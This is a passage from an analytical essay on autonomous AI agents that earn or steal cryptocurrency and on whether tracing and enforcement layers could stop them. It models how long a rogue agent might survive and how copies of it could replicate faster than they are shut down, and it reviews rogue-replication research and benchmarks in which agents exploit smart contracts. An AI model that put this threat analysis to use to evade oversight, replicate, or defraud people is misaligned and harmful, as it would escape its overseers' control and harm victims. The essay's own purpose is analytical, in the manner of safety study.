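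Linking payments has helped ordinary fraud victims mainly when the sums were larger. In June 2025 the US government sought forfeiture of $225.3 million in USDT that it connected to investment scams with more than 400 suspected victims. Investigators traced the money even though the launderers had moved it through hundreds of thousands of transactions. There is no well-known case in which tracing many obscure losses of a few dollars each led to a prosecution.

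### What automation makes cheaper

Automated tracing could make such cases more common. In the earlier example of 1,000 losses of $300, acting on the whole series was worth $25,000 more than it cost. If software cuts the cost of checking whether a complaint belongs to such a series to $50, the check is worthwhile whenever the chance of finding a series is greater than 1 in 500.

Independent research shows that much of this work can be automated. *Watch Your Back* (2022) describes a program that starts from a criminal campaign's known addresses and follows payments both backwards and forwards to find the campaign's links with other campaigns and outside services. Tsuchiya and colleagues grouped address-poisoning attempts without any police powers. Neither study measured how much money an investigator would save, and investigators would still have to connect a group of addresses to a named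 suspect.

Investigators can also use the ledger to find victims who have not complained. The FBI's Operation Level Up looks for people who are paying into crypto investment scams and warns them. By the end of 2024 it had contacted 4,323 people, 76% of whom did not know they were being defrauded. The FBI estimated that it had saved them $286 million, or about $66,000 each. The same approach might work for smaller losses, but a warning call costs the FBI about the same whether the victim stands to lose $66,000 or $30.

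Tracing companies also update their labels for old payments. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) raised the company's estimate of illicit transactions in 2023 from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year, largely because it had identified more of the addresses involved. The estimate comes from a company that sells tracing and benefits when crime looks widespread. The report attributes much of the increase to organisations, such as sellers on the marketplace Huione, rather than small operators.

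Software does less to reduce the work that follows tracing. Money Laundering News notes that arrests and convictions often depend on witnesses and electronic communications as well as tracing. Officials still have to demand records from exchanges, interview people and prepare for court, which takes about as long for a $900 fraud as for a $90,000 one.

### Where the trail ends

Some cryptocurrencies hide the information that clustering needs. Monero conceals amounts and mixes the real source of each payment with decoys. But in 2018 Malte Möser and colleagues found that analysis could reveal the real source for about 62% of the early Monero inputs that used decoys. Later versions of the software fixed the weakness but could not hide the payments already on the ledger.

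Agents mostly use stablecoins on public chains, so Monero would help them only if their suppliers accepted it. Investigators more often have difficulty because money moves between tokens and chains. *A Survey of Transaction Tracing Techniques for Blockchain Systems* (2025) notes the recent spread of services that exchange tokens without taking custody of them. Such a service may have no customer records for investigators to request.

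Even a successful trace can end at a business that investigators can't identify. Alona Katz, who leads the Brooklyn District Attorney's cryptocurrency unit, told ICIJ that her team repeatedly follows scam victims' savings to what appear to be crypto-to-cash shops in Ukraine. She can't determine from the tracing software who runs the shops or where they are, which makes recovering the money nearly impossible. These victims have lost their life savings, so small losses don't explain the failure to recover the money.

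### When clustering implicates the wrong person

Cheaper monitoring also means more mistakes. *Heuristic-Based Address Clustering in Cardano Blockchain* (2025) warns that a transaction can include several users' addresses, which the co-spending heuristic then wrongly treats as belonging to one user. Such false links probably created the study's improbably large clusters. *Safeguarding the Evidential Value of Forensic Cryptocurrency Investigations* adds that bad clustering can lead to false convictions as well as missed ones.

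The risk of false alerts is greatest when a system searches everyone and few are guilty. Suppose 50 of the roughly 490,000 addresses that made x402 payments on Base belonged to fraudulent agents, and a monitoring system caught all 50 but also wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 innocent addresses. It would flag about 490 innocent addresses, so roughly nine out of ten alerts would be wrong. Somebody would have to check each alert, which would use up part of the saving, or freeze the addresses without checking.

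A defendant can challenge clustering evidence at trial, as Sterlingov did, but the holder of a frozen stablecoin balance has to object after losing access to the money and may wait more than a year to get it back. Lowering the threshold for investigation therefore doesn't justify lowering the standard of proof for a freeze.

### Telling an agent from a person

Clustering can show that one party controls 40 addresses, but not whether that party is a person, a simple script or an AI agent. The ledger records that someone used the right private key, and any of the three could produce the same signature.

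An address that trades every few seconds, day and night, probably isn't operated by hand. In 2024 Thomas Niedermayer, Pietro Saggese and Bernhard Haslhofer trained a program to separate bots from people on Ethereum, using 270 addresses they had already labelled. It was right only 83% of the time. Its results also didn't show whether an AI model was making the decisions, since ordinary trading bots have run around the clock for years. Such a program would have less data on an address that trades slowly, and a person can approve payments that an agent has drafted.

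Courts already face a version of this problem with human defendants. Bishop (2026) reports in *CyberSec Pro Stole $53M In Uranium Finance Heist, Jury Told* that Spalletta's lawyers said the government could not show "whose fingers were on the keyboard". The jury convicted him after a little over two hours.

Investigators may be able to stop an agent without knowing who is running it. If the agent pays for its computing on a public chain, its payments could lead them to the hosting firm, just as Zhong's $800 payment led to him. The firm's billing records might then show which machine the money paid for. The trail is weaker if the agent buys computing through a reseller or an operator pays the bill by card, because the ledger would not connect the agent's address to the machine.

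## How long an agent could last and how much it could gain

An agent's hazard is the chance that, in a given month, a traced payment, a victim's complaint or a routine check will lead somebody to stop it. Nobody has measured this hazard for AI agents, but simple arithmetic shows how low it would have to be for an agent to last indefinitely.

### A constant hazard

Suppose that five layers could each stop an agent and that they work independently. In any month, the hosting firm has a 2% chance of stopping it, the AI company 1.5%, and a token issuer, an exchange and the police 0.5% each. These add up to a hazard of h = 5% a month. The chance that the agent is still running after t months is

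e^(−h × t)

where e is about 2.718. The agent has an even chance of lasting 14 months and a 5% chance of lasting five years. If the hazards added up to only 0.5% a month, it would have an even chance of lasting 11.6 years and a 74% chance of lasting five.

Because the layers' hazards add together, one layer that acts is enough to limit an agent's life. If the hosting firm acted and the other four layers never did, h would be 2% and the median life just under three years. A layer whose threshold the agent never crosses adds nothing to h. Even if no layer ever acted, the agent's hazard would be above zero, because it can also stop when a thief empties its wallet, when it can't pay its bills, or when a software update breaks it, as Monero's updates seem to have broken many mining campaigns.

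An agent with any constant chance of being stopped, however small, will eventually be stopped. At 0.5% a month, about 5% of agents would last 50 years and one in 400 would last a century.

### A falling hazard

An agent has a chance of lasting forever only if its hazard falls fast enough for the monthly hazards to add up to a finite total, H, over the whole future. The chance that it is never stopped is then e^(−H). If the hazard starts at 5% a month and halves every year, H is about 0.87 and the chance is 42%. If the hazard instead falls to a half of its starting value after one year, a third after two, a quarter after three and so on, the total grows without limit and the agent is certain to be stopped eventually.

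| Monthly hazard | Median life | Chance of lasting 5 years | Chance of lasting 50 years | Chance of lasting forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, constant | 14 months | 5% | Almost none | None |
| 0.5%, constant | 11.6 years | 74% | 5% | None |
| 5% at first, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on | 26 months | 34% | 9% | None |
| 5% at first, halving every year | 28 months | 43% | 42% | 42% |

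The hazard seems unlikely to halve every year for an agent that keeps taking money, because each new victim might complain, the total loss keeps rising, and better tracing tools can link payments that have been on the ledger for years. Some evidence is lost over time as victims forget what happened and firms delete old records. The hazard is therefore more likely to fall for an agent that took money for a year and then stopped.

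Data on long-lived operations can also make the hazard seem to fall over time when each agent's hazard is constant. Suppose half of all agents have a hazard of 5% a month and the other half 0.5%, for an average of 2.75%. After five years, 94% of the survivors come from the low-hazard half, and the average hazard among survivors is about 0.8%. The average has fallen only because most of the high-hazard agents are gone.

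### Layers that inform each other

In practice, layers of enforcement often depend on the same information. Suppose that each of five layers has a 20% chance of stopping an agent within a year. If the layers work independently, about 33% of agents survive the year. If all five depend on a complaint from the same victim, and there is a 20% chance that the victim complains, 80% survive. Adding a sixth layer that depends on the same complaint would not change that figure.

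An alert at one layer can make the others much more likely to act, as when a hosting firm discovers a fraud and tells the issuer, the exchange and the police. An agent's risk of being stopped could therefore stay close to zero for years and then jump within a day. How long the agent lasts would depend mostly on when the first alert comes, and AI companies have taken months to discover intrusions by their own agents. It would also depend on whether the layer that raises the alert tells the others, because a host that quietly closes an account stops the agent on one machine without informing any other layer.

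### One agent and a population of copies

Stopping one agent achieves less if it has already copied itself. Let r be the rate at which each running copy makes another, and h the rate at which others stop each copy. If r is no higher than h, the agent and its copies are certain to die out eventually. If r is higher, they may still die out early, while there are only a few copies.

Let q be the chance that a line starting from one copy dies out. The next thing to happen is either a stop, with probability h/(r + h), or a new copy, with probability r/(r + h). In the second case there are two copies, and both of their lines have to die out. So

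q = h/(r + h) + r/(r + h) × q²

When the copying rate r is greater than the rate h at which others stop copies, a line starting from one copy dies out with probability q = h/r. If each copy makes another at a rate of 10% a month and others stop copies at 5% a month, that probability is 50%. With three copies whose fates are independent, the chance that all three lines die out is 12.5%. If r is only 6%, a single copy's line has an 83% chance of dying out. So the condition Qu and colleagues proposed, that copies appear faster than others take them down, isn't enough, because most lines starting from one copy would still die out if copying were only slightly faster.

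A line that survives its early months tends to grow. If r stayed at 10% a month and h at 5%, the average population after ten years would be about 400 for each original copy. But the rates are unlikely to stay the same as the line grows, because more copies attract more attention and compete for the same work. Suppose r stays at 5% a month, while h is 2% plus 0.01 percentage points for every copy running. The population then levels off at around 300, where the two rates are equal. The layers would limit the population without eliminating it, and it could last for a very long time.

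That result assumes that copies are stopped independently of each other. If every copy uses the same AI company's model, the company might recognise the pattern and ban them all at once. With a 5% chance each year of an event that stops every copy, the population has an even chance of lasting about 14 years, whether it has 300 members or 300,000. A population can far outlast its members, but it can't last forever unless the risk of such an event falls towards zero.

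All these values of r and h are invented, because nobody has measured either rate for AI agents outside a laboratory. A rate has been measured for a different kind of software, the Conficker worm. Its infections fell by 37% a year in the median country, which is equivalent to a hazard of about 3.9% a month, net of any new infections. Unlike an agent on a rented server, though, Conficker did not have to pay for the computers it ran on.

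### Evidence on self-replication

In 2024 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published an analysis of "rogue replication", in which hypothetical future agents outside human control earn money, obtain computing power and multiply. METR found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching a large scale, but the authors disagreed about how much the threat mattered.

Laboratory tests since then have covered parts of the process. In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute reported that leading models could do many of the separate tasks that replication requires, but struggled with others, such as passing identity checks and keeping copies running. Later models have scored better. A high score doesn't give a value for r, because the tests use simplified settings where nobody is trying to shut the copies down.

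An agent may not need to copy its model to replicate itself. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a forum post from March 2026, discusses agents built on OpenClaw, a popular open-source framework. These agents differ from one another only in a set of text files of about 50 kilobytes, less than a millionth the size of a large model's weights. An agent running from a copy of these files on a new server can call the same AI company's model over the internet. According to the post, the technical work is well within the abilities of current models, but over time the copy would need to raise money.

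Such a copy is easy to make but depends on more outsiders than one that carries its own model. The post lists the hosting firm, the AI company and payment services among those who could interrupt it. According to the post, action by AI companies is only a partial answer because an agent can switch to another company's model, and people would probably have trouble noticing the agent in the first place. If the agent does no visible harm, it looks like any other small web application.

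*Personality Self-Replicators* compares the danger to computer viruses rather than to an AI takeover, and cites the malware Emotet. Authorities from eight countries seized Emotet's servers and arrested people in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year. Because Emotet had human operators, its return shows how hard it is to stop a criminal business for good but doesn't show how well software can recover by itself.

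The post proposes testing whether an agent can set itself up with a host and keep running for a week, and how often agents try to do so unprompted. The results would help narrow down r. Allen and colleagues also consider it an open research question which threats from autonomous agents are realistic.

### Saving a small surplus

An agent could run for decades without gaining much influence. It can gain influence only if it earns more than it spends on computing and, if it is doing something unlawful, stays small enough that the layers don't act against it.

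An agent with $2,000 a month left after paying its bills would save $240,000 in ten years, or about $311,000 if it invested the money at 5% a year. That would pay an experienced American software engineer for a year or two. But with a hazard of 5% a month, only one in 400 agents would last ten years, and the average agent would save about $40,000 before it stopped. With a hazard of 0.5% a month, 55% would last ten years, and average savings over that period would be about $180,000.

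If the money came from fraud, the agent's savings and number of victims would both grow. Say it spends $1,000 a month on computing, so that it needs to take $3,000 a month, or $300 from each of ten people. After about five and a half years it would have 667 victims, which is the number of linked complaints that makes acting worthwhile in the earlier example with a $200,000 threshold. By then it would have saved about $134,000, more than twice the median balance that Tether freezes.

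The agent could keep its balance low by spending the surplus, but it would then deal with more suppliers, each of which could notice something suspicious. Spending the surplus would not reduce the victims' losses either. If nobody linked the complaints, the agent might still continue for the full ten years and defraud 1,200 people.

### Thefts from smart contracts

An agent could gain money much faster by finding a flaw in a smart contract and draining the contract's funds. Several groups have tested this on copies of blockchains, where no real money moves.

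In a 2025 project for Anthropic and the research programme MATS, Xiao, Killian and colleagues had agents examine 2,849 recently published contracts with no known flaws. They chose them from 9.4 million contracts on BNB Chain, keeping only traded tokens with public source code and at least $1,000 available on exchanges. An agent using GPT-5 found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in total. Running it on all the contracts cost $3,476, so the profit was about $109 per flaw.

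That profit is too small to show that an agent could support itself this way. One flaw accounted for about $2,500 of the total, and without it the search would have lost more than $2,000. An independent researcher also found one of the two flaws and rescued the money at risk, and a real thief used the other to take about $1,000 four days after the agent found it. If rivals beat an agent to the money in half of such cases, it earns about $924 per flaw, while each flaw costs $1,738 to find.

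Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built this kind of race into a formula. An attacker and a defender each pay $3 to scan a contract and are equally likely to find a flaw first. If V is the amount that a thief could take, the attacker's average profit per scan is

(share of contracts with a flaw) × V/2 − $3

Gervais and Zhou set the defender's reward for reporting a flaw at 10% of V, so the defender needs a contract worth ten times as much as the attacker does to break even.

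| Share of contracts with a flaw | Attacker breaks even at | Defender breaks even at |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $6,000 | $60,000 |
| 0.01% | $60,000 | $600,000 |
| 0.001% | $600,000 | $6 million |

The result depends heavily on how common flaws are. Xiao and colleagues found them in about 0.07% of contracts, but only after filtering out nearly all the contracts on the chain. The formula also assumes that a scan always finds a flaw if there is one, but the best model in Gervais and Zhou's tests succeeded in 54% of its attempts on known cases. The formula leaves out the cost of equipment and of people to check the results.

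Gervais and Zhou worry that attackers will pull ahead because they can reinvest more. A $100,000 theft would pay for about 33,000 further scans, compared with 3,300 for a defender who reported the same flaw. But 33,000 scans would cover Xiao and colleagues' 2,849 contracts more than eleven times. The attacker would run out of promising contracts on that chain before it ran out of money, which limits how fast it could grow.

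Newer models are better at writing the attack itself. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) had agents repeat 200 past thefts on copies of the blockchains as they stood at the time. GPT-5.2 took $9.2 million, GPT-5.4 took $25.3 million, and GPT-5.5 took $57.4 million at a cost of $2.39 per case. DeepSeek V4 Pro took $44.7 million at $0.37 per case. If 0.01% of contracts had flaws, cutting the cost of a full search from $3 to $0.37 would lower the attacker's break-even point from $60,000 to $7,400.

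However, finding unknown flaws is harder than what these agents did, because Huang and colleagues told them which function was flawed and what type of flaw it had. Without this information, the agent using GPT-5.5 picked the right function about half the time, even though every contract in the test had a flaw. The models' training data may also have included accounts of some of the thefts.

Simulations also leave out much of the competition on a live chain, where a rival's bot may see a profitable transaction waiting and get its own processed first. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench*, which presents another test of this kind, acknowledges that the test excludes behaviour that depends on precise timing.

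Most of the money in all these studies comes from a few cases. In one of Xiao and colleagues' tests, which used thefts more recent than the models' training data, two flaws accounted for 92% of the $4.6 million that agents took. Among the 539 past thefts for which Huang and colleagues had a profit figure, the median profit was $49,000 and the average was $2.1 million. GPT-5.5 recovered almost the same average share of the original thief's profit as GPT-5.4 (44% against 43%), so a few large cases must explain most of the difference in their totals. Validators have intervened most often in response to large thefts, but an agent that avoided such thefts to escape attention would give up most of the possible income.

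### Whether growth brings an agent into sight

One view is that an agent can't become powerful without becoming visible. As it grows, it holds larger balances for an issuer to notice and deals more with firms that sell computing. If it takes more money, it also leaves more victims and more payments for investigators to link together. On this view, the layers don't need to catch every small agent, because those that matter will grow until somebody acts against them.

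However, many small agents could together do what one large agent could not. In The Block's *AI agents could make today's billion-dollar crypto hacks look like 'pennies'* (2026), Ryan Kirkley, the head of a payments company, says hackers used to ignore a person worth $20,000 because the money didn't justify the work, but "now I can have an agent that goes after everyone." This is an opinion from an industry panel, but the reasoning is sound, because more people become worth attacking when an attack costs less.

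Making attacks cheaper doesn't make victims less likely to report them, though. A $20,000 loss is about the average in complaints to the FBI's centre, so the people Kirkley has in mind would often report it. The argument is more convincing for losses of a few dollars, where Wall's de minimis trap applies.

Large numbers of small agents could do harm. If 1,000 agents each made $2,000 a month from fraud, together they would gain $24 million a year, and their victims would lose more. Whether they would have much influence is less clear. To spend the money on one large project, they would have to send it to each other or to the same recipient, and those payments could link them. If they never combined it, each would have only its own savings. Copies of one model might pursue the same aim without communicating, for example by each donating to the same cause, but the recipient would still see 1,000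 donations.

The growth argument also assumes that somebody will act once an agent is visible. Ethereum did not reverse the $1.5 billion Bybit theft, although everyone could see it. A large agent would be more likely to cross an enforcement threshold, but whoever noticed it would still need a way to reach its money or machines.

Lawful wealth is a bigger gap in the argument, because an agent that breaks no law never crosses an enforcement threshold, however rich it gets. It doesn't have to hide, and publicity may help it, as it helped Terminal of Truths. It could keep growing without the extra risk that growth brings to a thief, and tracing its payments would only confirm that the money came from lawful sources.
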